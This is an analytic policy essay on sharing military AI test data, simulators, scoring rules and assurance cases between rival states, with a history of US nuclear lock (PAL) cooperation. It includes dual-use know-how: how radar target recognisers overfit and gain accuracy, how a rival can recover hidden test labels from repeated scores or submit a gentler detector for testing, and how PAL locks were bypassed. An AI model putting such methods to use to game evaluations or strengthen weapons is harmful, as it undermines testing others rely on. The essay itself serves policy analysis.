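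A library also shows which foreign vehicles its owner has managed to measure and how the owner's own vehicles look to a radar. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes an American set that pairs real radar images with simulated ones. At a wavelength of about 3 centimetres, even small hatches affect the image, so the dataset's makers matched the position of doors and hatches on their computer models to photographs of the real vehicles. The public part includes American M1 and M60 tanks, but only from angles between 10° and 80° of the full circle. The whole set is available only to US government agencies and their contractors.

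### MSTAR, a test that became a textbook

The best-known public library is MSTAR, which the US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA collected in 1995 and 1996 at sites in Alabama and Florida. It covers ten types of vehicle, of which eight are Soviet-designed weapons, such as the T-72 tank, and the others are a Soviet truck and an American bulldozer. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, counts 17,096 radar images, 14,557 of vehicles and 2,539 of a metal test shape. India and many other countries use the T-72, so the United States also released information about their equipment when it published the set.

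Researchers using MSTAR usually train on 3,671 images that the radar took looking down at 17° and test on 3,203 that it took at 15°. This division is only a convention, and anyone could train on both groups. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, calls such evaluations unrealistic because researchers know both groups in advance. Liu and colleagues report that more than half of studies in the field still rely on MSTAR. Their own military university used it for years before building a larger successor.

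The best networks now classify about 99% of the MSTAR test images correctly, but that figure is misleading. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicles, then trained and tested a network on what was left. The network still identified the right vehicle 73% of the time.

| Images | Whole image | Vehicle blanked out | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
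| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as in training | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

The network could do this because the ground around each vehicle looked much the same in the training and test images. In new places the ground led to errors, and the network did better when the images showed only the vehicle.

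A rival that trained on MSTAR therefore gained less than a score of 99% suggests. Blanking out the vehicle is also a general method that a sender could explain without sharing any images. The rival's officers would learn from it that their detector had memorised the field in the background. But the engineers would also learn how to gain 8 percentage points in new scenes, so the method would improve performance as well as measure it.

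### What a recipient gains from more pictures

The value of shared pictures depends on what the recipient already has. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training pictures, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. If a doubling adds 5 points, a recipient with 2,000 pictures gains 5 points from 2,000 similar ones, while one with 200,000 gains less than a tenth of a point.

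Pictures improve a detector far more when they fill a gap in its training data. Shaya trained networks on 230 images of each vehicle type from the ATRNet-STAR set. Networks trained on images from a single downward angle recognised 83% to 89% of vehicles at that angle. Accuracy fell to about 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, and to 26% when it was 45° away. A few thousand pictures from a missing angle could therefore turn a nearly useless detector into a fairly good one. The same pictures also make the best test, because they expose a weakness the recipient didn't know about.

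A sender might respond by sharing only part of a library, but that can cause accidents. Shaya found that when most vehicles had training images at the test angle and a few did not, accuracy for those few was 9%, compared with 22% when no vehicle had such images. The network mostly misclassified them as vehicles that had training images at that angle. If a sender supplied steep-angle images of tanks but none of buses, the rival's drone might become more likely to mistake a bus for a tank.

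Simulated radar images are easing the shortage of measured ones. Camus and colleagues, who include staff of France's defence procurement agency, downloaded ordinary 3D models of the MSTAR vehicles from the internet and calculated how radar waves would bounce off them. One graphics card produced 21,600 images in under ten minutes. A recogniser trained only on simulated images identified 86% of the real MSTAR vehicles, and 87% after the team made the simulated ground more varied. It can't have memorised the fields where the MSTAR images were taken, because it never trained on those images.

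The team still needed MSTAR to find out whether its simulation worked. A recipient could likewise keep its promise never to train on shared pictures and still improve its weapons, by using the pictures to test several simulators and keeping the one whose recogniser scored best.

### Simulators that train what they test

A simulator can produce new situations without limit, so it is even more useful for training than a fixed set of pictures. DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials showed how quickly AI agents that fly simulated fighters can improve in one. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator that Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built for the contest. Eight teams trained agents to fly in it, and APL used it to test those agents. APL also wrote computer opponents for the tests and gave them to the teams beforehand for practice.

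At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled just to fly, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI’s Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. The winning agent, from the small company Heron Systems, later learned from at least 4 billion training examples. In August 2020 it beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in the simulator, Johns Hopkins APL reported.

Such agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent tries an action, the simulator returns the outcome and a number called the reward, and a program adjusts the agent so that it gets more reward over time. APL's best opponents learned by fighting older copies of themselves. When a new version won often enough, APL's software added it to the collection of opponents and continued training against the larger collection. Each test result therefore determined which opponents the agent trained against next.

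DARPA planned AlphaDogfight as a first step towards Air Combat Evolution, a larger programme in which agents would train in simulation, then fly small drones and finally full-size F-16s. In 2023 the programme's agents flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a crewed one. Skills can also move between simulators. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj and Schneider (2025) trained fighter agents in one simulator and connected them to VR-Forces, a widely used military simulation tool, where people could fight them.

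A rival can already build much of this from public parts. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents a free simulator of long-range air combat with models of the American F-15, F-16, F/A-18 and F-22. Tan works at China's Air Force Engineering University. The simulator uses JSBSim, the same open-source flight software that AlphaDogfight used. On a desktop computer, it runs a one-against-one fight about 104 times faster than real time. An agent trained only on the F-16 won 45.5% of its fights in four other aircraft, after adjustments to their flight controls.

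Public simulators lack reliable figures for real missiles and radars. Sun and Tan describe their comparison of two ways of guiding a missile as a rough check, not a validation of a real weapon. A sender's military simulator could supply such figures, and more accurate figures would make it more useful for both testing and training. The sender could reduce the risk of helping a rival train its agents by sharing a simulator with detailed weather, civilian traffic and radio failures but only crude weapons. Testers could use it to check whether an agent stops attacking when it loses contact with its operator, and a rival's agent trained in it would mainly get better at stopping. But the rival could add its own weapon models and use the realistic surroundings to practise attacks.

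Armed forces are also linking simulation more closely to development. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced Ender's Foundry, a project to speed up AI-enabled simulation and connect it to development and operations. According to Air Combat Command, a US Air Force wargaming system called WarMatrix kept a large set of data from a recent wargame for later analysis. Officers could use records like these to evaluate a planning aid, and engineers could use them to train one.

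### When the score becomes the reward

To judge an agent automatically, testers write a scoring function, which turns the agent's behaviour into a number. In reinforcement learning, the same function can serve as the reward. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) gives agents 1,000 points for a victory and takes away 1,000 for a defeat, and a test could use the same rule. Developers of language models similarly use mathematics and programming problems for training, with a program checking each answer to determine the reward.

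A detailed score is better for training than a simple one. An agent that learns only at the end whether it won has no way of knowing which of its thousands of actions helped. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, for example for pointing at the enemy or dodging a missile. Sun and Tan's simulator adds them up as

r = Σⱼ wⱼrⱼ

where each rⱼ measures one aspect of the agent's behaviour and the weight wⱼ sets how much it counts. A sender that shares only wins and losses gives a rival much less help than one that shares a full scorecard. DeMay and colleagues warn that these extra rewards can also encourage behaviour that nobody intended, so a borrowed scorecard may not work well.

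A rival that receives a test chooses its own scoring weights. Suppose the test gives 10 points for each hit and subtracts 50 for each attack on a civilian vehicle. Agent A makes nine hits and one wrongful attack, and scores 40. Agent B makes six hits and no wrongful attacks, and scores 60. If the rival sets the penalty to zero, A scores 90 and B still scores 60, so training will favour A, the more dangerous agent.

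The sender could avoid this by sharing only the part of the score that counts wrongful attacks. An agent trained on that part alone would learn never to fire. The rival would have to combine it with its own reward for hits, which any rival that trains combat agents must already have. The shared part could then make the agent more careful without teaching it to fight. But the rival could use it only in a simulator with realistic civilians.

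### An empty test harness

An evaluation harness runs a test but contains no pictures or scenarios of its own. The UK's AI Security Institute has published Inspect, a harness for language models. JATIC, a programme in the Pentagon's AI office, builds tools for testing AI and has released several to the public.

An older American harness shows how close such software can be to training software. In 2003 the US Air Force released AdaptSAPS, a set of more than a dozen programs for testing recognisers that keep learning while in use. It gives the recogniser an MSTAR image, records its answer and then reveals whether the image contained a target, so that the recogniser can learn from it. Each image is therefore used first for testing and then for training. Users supply their own recogniser and can define new tests with different vehicles and backgrounds.

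AdaptSAPS also has a scoring rule:

score = (E + (1 − D)) / 2

E measures how far the recogniser's stated confidence is from the truth, and D measures how well it separates targets from everything else. Lower scores are better. An army that has never measured calibration could learn from this rule without receiving any pictures.

A harness can still save engineers time. APL built the AlphaDogfight simulator quickly because it could start with open-source software. If automatic scoring cuts a test from a week to a day, engineers can try about seven times as many versions in a year. But a lagging state can already download Inspect or the public Pentagon tools, so a sender gives away only what its own harness adds to them. That may be little if the harness only scores pictures, but a lot if it connects to real radars and flight computers. Sharing that second kind of harness would also reveal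 how the sender's weapons work. China has less to gain, since Liu and colleagues have published their own code for comparing 15 recognition methods.

### Content that a rival may train on

Another option is to share surrogate data, such as pictures of non-military objects that pose similar problems. *Wide angle SAR data for target discrimination research* describes a public US Air Force dataset with 33 civilian vehicles. Such pictures reveal nothing about the sender's tanks and are well suited to testing whether a drone mistakes a bus for a target.

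Surrogate test data can still help a rival recognise weapons. Liu and colleagues trained networks on their 40 types of civilian vehicle, then gave them only five examples of each object in other collections. The earlier training greatly improved recognition of other vehicles and of aircraft, but made little difference for ships. Surrogate tests are also less reliable, because a detector that recognises parked vans may miss a tank under a net. A sender that chooses surrogates more like tanks gets a better test but also gives the rival better training material.

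Some test content would do little harm even if a rival trained on it. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* reports tests of how language models advise governments in foreign-policy crises. Qwen2, a Chinese model, chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time, and the American models Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it about as often. CSIS proposes that China and the United States test any AI that supports nuclear, military or crisis decisions, without exchanging source code, model weights or classified data.

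The United States would benefit if China trained its models on shared crisis scenarios until they recommended less escalation. But the models might learn to recommend restraint only in those scenarios, and officials might then trust them too much in a real crisis. Testers could check for this by withholding some scenarios. They would also have to choose the shared ones carefully, because test scenarios can reveal how a government expects a war to begin.

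### Keeping the test hidden

A sender can keep the pictures and offer to run the test itself, but the rival would then have to hand over its detector, as the AlphaDogfight teams handed their agents to APL. Those teams were working for DARPA, whereas a rival would be giving its enemy a copy of a weapon's AI, and the enemy could try disguises against it until one worked. If the rival runs the test on its own computers instead, it can copy the pictures.

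A neutral country or an international body could hold both the pictures and the detector. Both sides would have to trust its staff and security, and it would be an obvious target for spies. The sender might therefore supply only pictures whose loss would do it little harm, which would make the test less useful.

Cryptography could remove the need for a trusted third party. In one method, the sender splits each pixel value into two random-looking numbers that add up to the original, and the rival splits the numbers in its network the same way. Each side's computer gets one part of everything. The two computers run the network together, and neither side learns anything except the final score. This is much slower than ordinary computing, especially for large networks. Sealed hardware is faster, but both sides must trust the chip's maker. Neither technique guarantees honest inputs. The rival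 could submit a more careful detector than the one it flies, and the sender could submit pictures with false labels.

Even if the labels of a test set are never shared, a rival can work them out from enough scores. Suppose it has 1,000 test pictures without their labels, which are either "tank" or "not a tank". It submits a full set of answers, then changes one answer at a time and checks whether the score rises. After 1,001 scores it knows every label. A more efficient method needs fewer scores, but still at least about 100, because an exact score out of 1,000 gives only about 10 bits of information and the labels contain 1,000 bits. If the sender reveals only whether the rival passed, the rival needs at least 1,000 attempts.

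If the pictures are hidden too, the rival can still submit many versions of its detector and keep the one with the best score. Suppose it submits 100 versions that each have a true accuracy of 90% and make their mistakes independently. On 1,000 pictures, luck alone will typically give the best one a score of about 92.4%. The rival's officers might then field that version with too much confidence, so unlimited scoring can make accidents more likely as well as leak information.

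Limiting the number of scores helps with both problems. Ten scores a year are of little use as a reward for training an agent that may need billions of examples. But the rival's engineers also learn little from a single score about what to repair. If the sender breaks the score down by weather and vehicle type, the engineers can see, for example, that their detector fails on buses in snow, but they also learn which vehicles the sender has measured.

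### What allies exchange

Even friendly governments use formal agreements to share testing. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) lists American test and evaluation agreements with 11 countries, including Britain, France and Australia. Under these agreements, countries can pay to use each other's test facilities, and the United States can send staff to work in foreign ones.

An ally can test a drone on an American range without receiving an American signature library. This still depends on trust, because the drone's cameras record every vehicle on the range and the ally's engineers can later train on the recordings. Stanley-Lockman says the sensitivity of data exchange is an obstacle to cooperation on military AI, and suggests using existing agreements to find out how willing allies are to exchange data for AI testing.

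## What do test plans and assurance cases reveal about how a force means to fight?

An ally that brings a drone to a foreign test range also has to bring a test plan. Even without pictures or results, a reader can learn from the plan where the ally's army expects to use the drone, against whom, and how well it has to work. The assurance case gives the army's reasons for trusting the drone, and those reasons depend on the kind of war the army expects.

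### What the two documents contain

The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), a public manual, sets out what an American test plan must cover. The plan describes the weapon's missions, the theatres where units will use it, and the conditions and threats they will face there. It states the performance users require and, for each trial, the conditions, the number of runs and, where appropriate, the statistical confidence. A schedule links the trials to decisions about production and fielding, so a reader can estimate when troops will receive the weapon.

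For AI-enabled weapons, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) also requires model cards and data cards. A model card describes a network's intended uses, performance and limitations, and a data card explains where its data came from. The test plan must also cover how testers will evaluate operators and the machine working together, and which later changes would require new tests. As issued in December 2024, these rules do not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, because the testing procedures for them were not mature enough.

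A test plan also shows how much its owner knows about the enemy. American testers have to justify their choice of threats by citing intelligence reports, and they need detailed data on enemy targets to judge how lethal a weapon is. A rival that reads the plan can therefore learn some of what the Americans know about it. If the plan lists a jammer that the rival thought was secret, the rival will start looking for the leak.

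Engineers often draw an assurance case in goal structuring notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Claims appear as "goals" and evidence as "solutions", and "strategies" explain how a large claim breaks down into smaller ones. Engineers attach context and assumptions to the claims that depend on them.

Under AMLAS, York's later guidance for machine learning, engineers build the argument in six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The intended use matters at every stage. For example, engineers can't argue that the training pictures are relevant without describing the places where the weapon will operate.

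### Five lines from an invented case

A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead, circles over an area until it finds a target, and then dives into the target. The lines below come from an invented assurance case whose top claim is that the munition attacks only armoured vehicles that its operator has approved.

| Line in the assurance case | What an enemy analyst would infer |
|---|---|
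| Claim: the munition stays within 50 metres of its route for 20 minutes without satellite navigation | The force expects jamming over a wide area |
| Context: trials cover shingle beaches, sea spray and temperatures from 5°C to 35°C | It expects to fight on a fairly warm coast, perhaps against a landing |
| Context: crews launch the munition 60 to 80 kilometres from its targets | Where to look for the crews, and which depots they can't reach |
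| Claim: fewer than 1 attack in 200 hits a vehicle that the operator did not approve | Commanders will tolerate up to about 5 wrongful strikes in 1,000 attacks |
| Assumption: one operator supervises eight munitions, and a munition turns away if no approval arrives within 10 seconds | A person approves each strike, but may have very little time to do it |

Some of these inferences need simple arithmetic. If the munition flies at 120 kilometres an hour, it covers 40 kilometres in 20 minutes, which suggests how wide a belt of jamming the force expects to cross. If all eight munitions need approval at once, the operator has an average of 1.25 seconds for each. The enemy could try to cause this by sending out many vehicles together.

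A line in a test plan reveals more when fewer other forces would have written it. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% estimate that the force is preparing for a coastal war. Sea spray is a common test condition, so perhaps 90% of forces preparing for one would include it, as would 30% of other forces. After reading about sea spray, the analyst should raise the estimate to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.21), or 56%. Shingle beaches are a much rarer test condition. If 60% of forces preparing for a coastal war would include them but only 2% of other forces would, that line alone would raise the estimate from 30% to 93%.

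An analyst can learn more from the lines of an assurance case together than separately, because few places have a warm shingle coast, a wide belt of jamming and room for launch crews at the right distance. But armies also write requirements for wars they don't expect, and a force that shares the document knowing its rival will read it could add a false line. A careful analyst would therefore compare the case with the force's exercises and purchases.

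### Redacting the case

The sender could delete the launch distance, which matters little to the safety argument, and replace "20 minutes" with "longer than any loss of satellite navigation that we expect". The argument would still make sense, but the reader would have to trust the sender's estimate of how long such a loss could last.

The argument fails if the sender deletes the beaches and temperatures, because the reader can no longer judge whether the trial conditions behind the figure of 1 in 200 resemble those of the war. If the sender also deletes the error rate and the operator's workload, the only claims left are ones any army could make about any weapon, that wrongful strikes are acceptably rare and that a person approves every attack.

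Careless redaction can also leave the secret in place. Suppose the sender blacks out the 1 in 200, but the test plan still shows 598 simulated attacks, 95% confidence and no wrongful strikes allowed. The analyst can work out the tolerated error rate, p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/598) ≈ 0.005, or 1 in 200

The sender could prevent this only by hiding the number of trials or the confidence level, and a reader needs both to judge how strong the evidence is.

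A redacted assurance case, with its theatre and figures removed, is little more than a template. A rival's engineers could still learn from it how to argue for the safety of their own munition, by filling in their own theatre and figures. But to judge whether the sender's munition is safe, they would need the details that the sender most wants to remove.

### What Washington already publishes

The United States has published much of its blank template for reviewing autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Reviewers check that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They also check that a weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended time and area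 will stop or get further input from its operator.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. An enemy would want to know most of those things, and the Pentagon publishes the list of criteria but not the details for each weapon. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

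A rival can't conclude from the directive that a person approves every American strike. The "appropriate" human judgment it requires may mean less than that, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human action. Some of these weapons, such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, need no senior review. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive requires unintended attacks to be kept to an "acceptable" level but gives no figure.

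The directive may also change soon. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline for updating it that passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version by early December, which leaves the 2023 text as the latest public one. The memorandum also requires a yearly review, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before.

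The memorandum provides for a classified annex, and agencies will publish their standard methods for testing AI only "where appropriate". A foreign government therefore can't assume that the public documents contain the whole policy.

### Talks as a source of intelligence

Governments can also learn about each other's weapons through talks. The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued that these would serve American security by giving the United States a view of China's successes and failures in AI. Without them, she warned, the United States might lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (reported in Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

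The White House memorandum directs intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that threatens the United States, including how other countries use it. A Chinese official who explains how a drone requests approval therefore has to assume the explanation will reach American war planners.

Beijing surely knew this before Chu spoke, since diplomats report what they hear. Chu's argument is also a reply to Americans who think talks are a favour to China. Still, such remarks make it harder for a Chinese official who favours openness to win support at home. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao connects American export controls, investment screening and company blacklists with Washington's declared aim of "winning the AI race". A government that sees American policy this way will probably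 suspect that questions about failures also serve that aim.

China's delegates can also learn from American questions. An American who asks whether Chinese munitions keep attacking after losing their radio link suggests that American intelligence doesn't know, and perhaps that American forces plan to jam the link. Both sides therefore have reason to choose their questions carefully and keep their answers vague.

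Beijing will probably be most willing to answer questions about principles and procedures, and exchanges so far have mostly stayed at that level. Experts convened by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have met unofficially since 2019 and written parallel American and Chinese lists of definitions, which became Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that the two sides had not agreed on a shared glossary, and that the American list had no entry for meaningful human control, an idea the Chinese side had begun to spell out.

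At a summit on military AI in Spain, a Chinese diplomat explained China's concept of "human-centered" military AI, but neither China nor the United States joined the summit's declaration, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

The two governments could limit the risk by exchanging answers to the same narrow question, such as whether a munition turns away when it loses its link. If both told the truth, each would give up about as much as it gained. But a false answer could be worse than none, because a navy that believes a munition will turn away might jam it and then fail to shoot it down.

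### Proving that a weapon needs approval

A state sometimes wants its rival to know how its weapons work. Suppose 50 of the invented munitions are circling near a border during a crisis. If the rival believes that none can attack without a person's approval, it can telephone the other government and wait. If it fears that a software fault could start an attack at any moment, it has a reason to shoot them down first. Modern Diplomacy similarly argues that openness about the thresholds for deploying AI would reduce misperceptions between the United States and China.

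But a munition that can't attack without approval also can't attack when the enemy jams its radio link. The line requiring approval would reassure the rival most, but it also reveals a way to stop the weapon. The owner might plan to drop the approval rule once a war began, and the rival would have to allow for that.

Engineers can prove part of the claim. They can place a small program, or gate, between the recognition network and the warhead's fuze, with a simple rule:

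attack = request from the network AND valid approval AND approval still in date

The rule is exact, so engineers can prove that the gate follows it, much as they can prove that a program has no memory errors. The gate blocks an unapproved attack whatever the network outputs, so engineers don't have to understand the network, but they do have to show that nothing else in the munition can set off the fuze.

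The rival also has to know that the munitions carry the program the engineers proved. Each munition could report a digital fingerprint of its software, but an altered program could report the proved program's fingerprint. Inspectors would have to open munitions and read the memory directly, which might reveal other secrets. If 10% of a large stock had altered software, inspectors who checked 29 munitions at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered munition (1 − 0.9^29).

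The owner could still load new software the next day. Under the US Department of Defense directive, before a weapon is fielded, reviewers must verify that tests have shown engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. An army can use the same ability to remove the weapon's restraints just as quickly.

The maker could put the gate on a chip that nobody can rewrite. Changing the rule would then mean replacing the chip, which takes longer and is easier for inspectors to detect. The maker would also have to replace the chip to correct a mistake in the gate.

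Even a perfect gate can't show that a person made the decision. It checks whether the approval message carries the right cryptographic signature, and a computer at the ground station could sign the message instead of an officer. An officer with 1.25 seconds for each request might also approve them all without looking. No proof about the munition's software can show whether a person decides, because that depends on what happens in the control room.

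A state can also try to reassure a rival by publishing its rules. If the government breaks them, leaks and awkward questions from legislators may give the rival some warning. A week after the White House ordered the new directive, the American senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update and asked what would reduce them if the update shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. Two other senators, Coons and Reed (2026), proposed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would make requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons harder to change by putting them into law.

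Published rules can also be unclear. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a January Pentagon memo had apparently removed the requirement for human judgment, although the directive still contained it. A foreign officer who read both would not know which one American commanders would follow.

The United States and China have not solved this problem even for nuclear weapons. They have agreed that humans should keep control of these weapons, but an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) still urged the two presidents to have their governments work out how to implement and verify that pledge. CNAS (2026) called in May for working-level expert talks on AI in nuclear operations.

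## What happened when nuclear states tried to share safety but not weapon design?

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of a state trying to make rivals' weapons safer without making them more capable. American engineers developed devices that stop a warhead from exploding by accident or without permission. The United States had good reason to want other nuclear states to use them, since an accidental explosion anywhere could start a war. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) compares four US decisions about whether to help another nuclear state: the Soviet Union in 1961–1963, China in 1990–1999, Pakistan in 1998–2003 and Russia in 1994–2007.

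Washington helped Moscow both times but refused to share its nuclear locks with China and Pakistan. Ding, a political scientist, attributes this mainly to how complex the technology was. Enemies can share a simple device that attaches to a weapon just by explaining the idea. Sharing a device built deep into the weapon also requires tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by working together and can't fully write down. Engineers will share that only with people they have come to trust.

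### From combination locks to built-in devices

Permissive action links (PALs) began as a way to keep allies from taking control of American bombs. According to a history of PALs on a Columbia University website, American inspectors at a German airfield found a German pilot sitting in an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons. The only American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The inspectors asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot took off without permission. He said he would shoot the pilot, and an inspector told him to shoot the bomb instead.

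The earliest control was a three-digit combination lock. Some of these locks blocked a space in the weapon where a part had to go, and others interrupted an electrical circuit. The electromechanical switches that followed took a four-digit number. The State Department's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) defines PALs as "coded switches" that supplement the rules on who may use a weapon.

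A thief who entered a different four-digit code every ten seconds would try all 10,000 in about 28 hours. Designers therefore made later PALs disable the weapon after too many wrong codes, and lengthened the codes to six and then twelve digits.

A thief could also wire around the lock, which was fairly easy while PALs were simply attached to the weapon's circuits. Designers responded by burying the lock deep inside the weapon. In some weapons they added a protective skin, so that cutting through it would ruin the weapon. These changes made PALs much more secure, but they meant nobody could fully explain a PAL without explaining part of the warhead around it.

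Other devices guard against accidents. An environmental sensing device keeps a warhead from arming until it has gone through the physical conditions of a normal flight. On a missile, these are strong acceleration, free fall and then deceleration. A warhead that falls off a truck doesn't experience that sequence, and neither does one stolen without its missile.

American warheads also have a barrier that keeps stray electricity away from the parts that set off the explosion. Power can pass through it only at switches called strong links. One link responds to a specific input from the operator, and another responds to flight conditions. If each link wrongly lets power through in fewer than 1 in 1,000 accidents, and the two fail independently, both will fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 accidents.

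The signal that operates a strong link is usually unclassified. It only has to be so unusual that a fire or a crash is very unlikely to produce it by chance, and publishing it doesn't make that more likely. A PAL has to defeat a thief who may have the weapon's drawings, so designers keep its workings secret. A state can therefore share more about devices that prevent accidents than about devices that stop a thief from using the weapon.

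Some protection against accidents, however, is part of the warhead's design. If a bullet or a fire sets off the ordinary explosive at one point, the warhead should not produce a nuclear explosion. To check this, designers have to model how the warhead explodes. When they began using three-dimensional computer models, they found the danger was greater than their two-dimensional models had suggested. Showing a rival state how to do this modeling would teach it a good deal about designing warheads.

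### The Soviet Union, China and Pakistan

In the early 1960s, the Americans told the Soviet Union about the concept of a PAL. An official described it in a speech, and scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed it at the unofficial Pugwash conferences. The Cuban missile crisis happened in the middle of this period, so even extreme hostility did not rule out this kind of help.

A Soviet engineer who heard that a coded switch could control a warhead could design one to fit Soviet warheads without a drawing or a sample. The Soviet version would differ from the American one, so neither side would learn how to open the other's locks. By the measures used earlier for AI, the recipient gained no combat performance and almost no knowledge of the sender's weapons. It is harder to establish whether sharing the idea reduced the risk of an accident, because the Soviet Union might have built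 such locks anyway.

By the time China asked for help in the 1990s, the best American permissive action links (PALs) were inside the weapon. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as a latecomer to nuclear science, safety and security that was "eager to learn". But its requests for help with PALs went unanswered. American officials feared that an explanation would teach others "to pick U.S. nuclear locks". They had reason to worry, because it is hard to explain why a lock resists tampering without discussing ways to tamper with it.

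American and Chinese nuclear laboratories started an exchange in 1994 on subjects such as storing and monitoring nuclear material. Their engineers had only about five years to get to know each other before it ended in 1999, the year that a congressional committee, in the Cox report, accused China of stealing American warhead secrets.

American officials debated sharing security techniques with Pakistan at least twice, after Pakistan's first nuclear tests in 1998 and after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) reproduces parts of a *New York Times* investigation into these debates. Many nuclear experts in the government wanted to offer permissive action links (PALs) because they thought Pakistan's arsenal was among the most vulnerable to terrorists. State Department officials ruled that sharing PALs would break American law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation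 Treaty. Others feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons or, according to RAND, that it would keep its own weapons at higher alert.

Pakistan was wary too, because its officials suspected that an American device might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States turn off Pakistan's weapons. They could have ruled this out only by taking the device apart, which would have taught them how American PALs worked. Sharing an idea in a speech avoids this problem, because the recipient builds its own device.

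The United States instead spent almost $100 million over six years on security around Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detection equipment and training, according to Fox News' *U.S. Is Secretly Helping Pakistan Guard Nuclear Arms*. None of this required discussing the inside of a warhead, but some of it, such as the helicopters, could also be used in combat, unlike a PAL, which only keeps a nuclear weapon locked. Washington was evidently more worried about revealing its own secrets than about making Pakistan's forces slightly stronger.

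### How American and Russian engineers came to trust each other

The most ambitious exchange began as the Soviet Union was collapsing. In the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), American and Russian participants recall how it grew.

In November 1991, while Congress was passing a law to help secure Soviet weapons, a Soviet delegation came to Washington and asked for emergency equipment and containers to store plutonium. The following year, engineers from the two countries began developing a container that could survive a crash or a fire. Rady Ilkaev, a Russian weapons scientist, visited Sandia, the American laboratory that specialises in the non-nuclear parts of warheads. He recalled that the visit succeeded because the topic was "completely understandable and completely unclassified".

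Even a container required some sensitive information. The Americans had to account for the size and heat output of Russian pits, the plutonium cores of warheads. Jerry Freedman, who worked on the project, called these "delicate issues". Safety assistance may therefore reveal information about the recipient's weapons as well as the sender's, and the recipient has to decide whether the help is worth that risk.

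In December 1992 Ilkaev suggested cooperating on dismantling warheads. The US government was slow to reply, so the American laboratories began smaller projects with permission from the State and Energy departments. In July 1993, six Americans met about 30 Russians in Ekaterinburg. The two sides planned workshops on risk assessment and secure transport, and thought a glossary would be useful. By the end of September they had 40 projects under way, worth $500,000 in total, and the Americans had met several hundred Russian nuclear specialists.

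These contacts led to the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement of 1994. Under it, engineers worked on subjects closer to the weapons, including a monitoring system called TOBOS. Ding uses this case to show that complex technology can pass between former enemies once their engineers know each other well.

The exchange had some effect on Russia's weapons work. Lev Ryabev, a senior official in Russia's nuclear ministry, said that joint research on computing, modelling and physics gave Russia no practical solutions for warheads. But he said it deepened Russian scientists' understanding and had a "positive impact" on those who maintained Russia's weapons. Maintaining a warhead includes making sure that it will still explode on command, so the research probably made Russia's warheads slightly more reliable. Ryabev's comments concerned joint work on the underlying science, which went well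 beyond locks and containers.

The participants helped to create this exchange and may remember it too fondly, but they also describe its decline. Roger Hagengruber, who started Sandia's programme, complained that the American government later became too involved and that companies tried to profit from the relationship. Russia's security service became stricter in response. One of Sandia's rules had been to always keep its word, but Hagengruber said many others broke their commitments to the Russians.

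### France and the uses of saying no

Ding's four cases don't include France, an ally that received American help in the 1970s. That help began with safety and moved towards weapon design.

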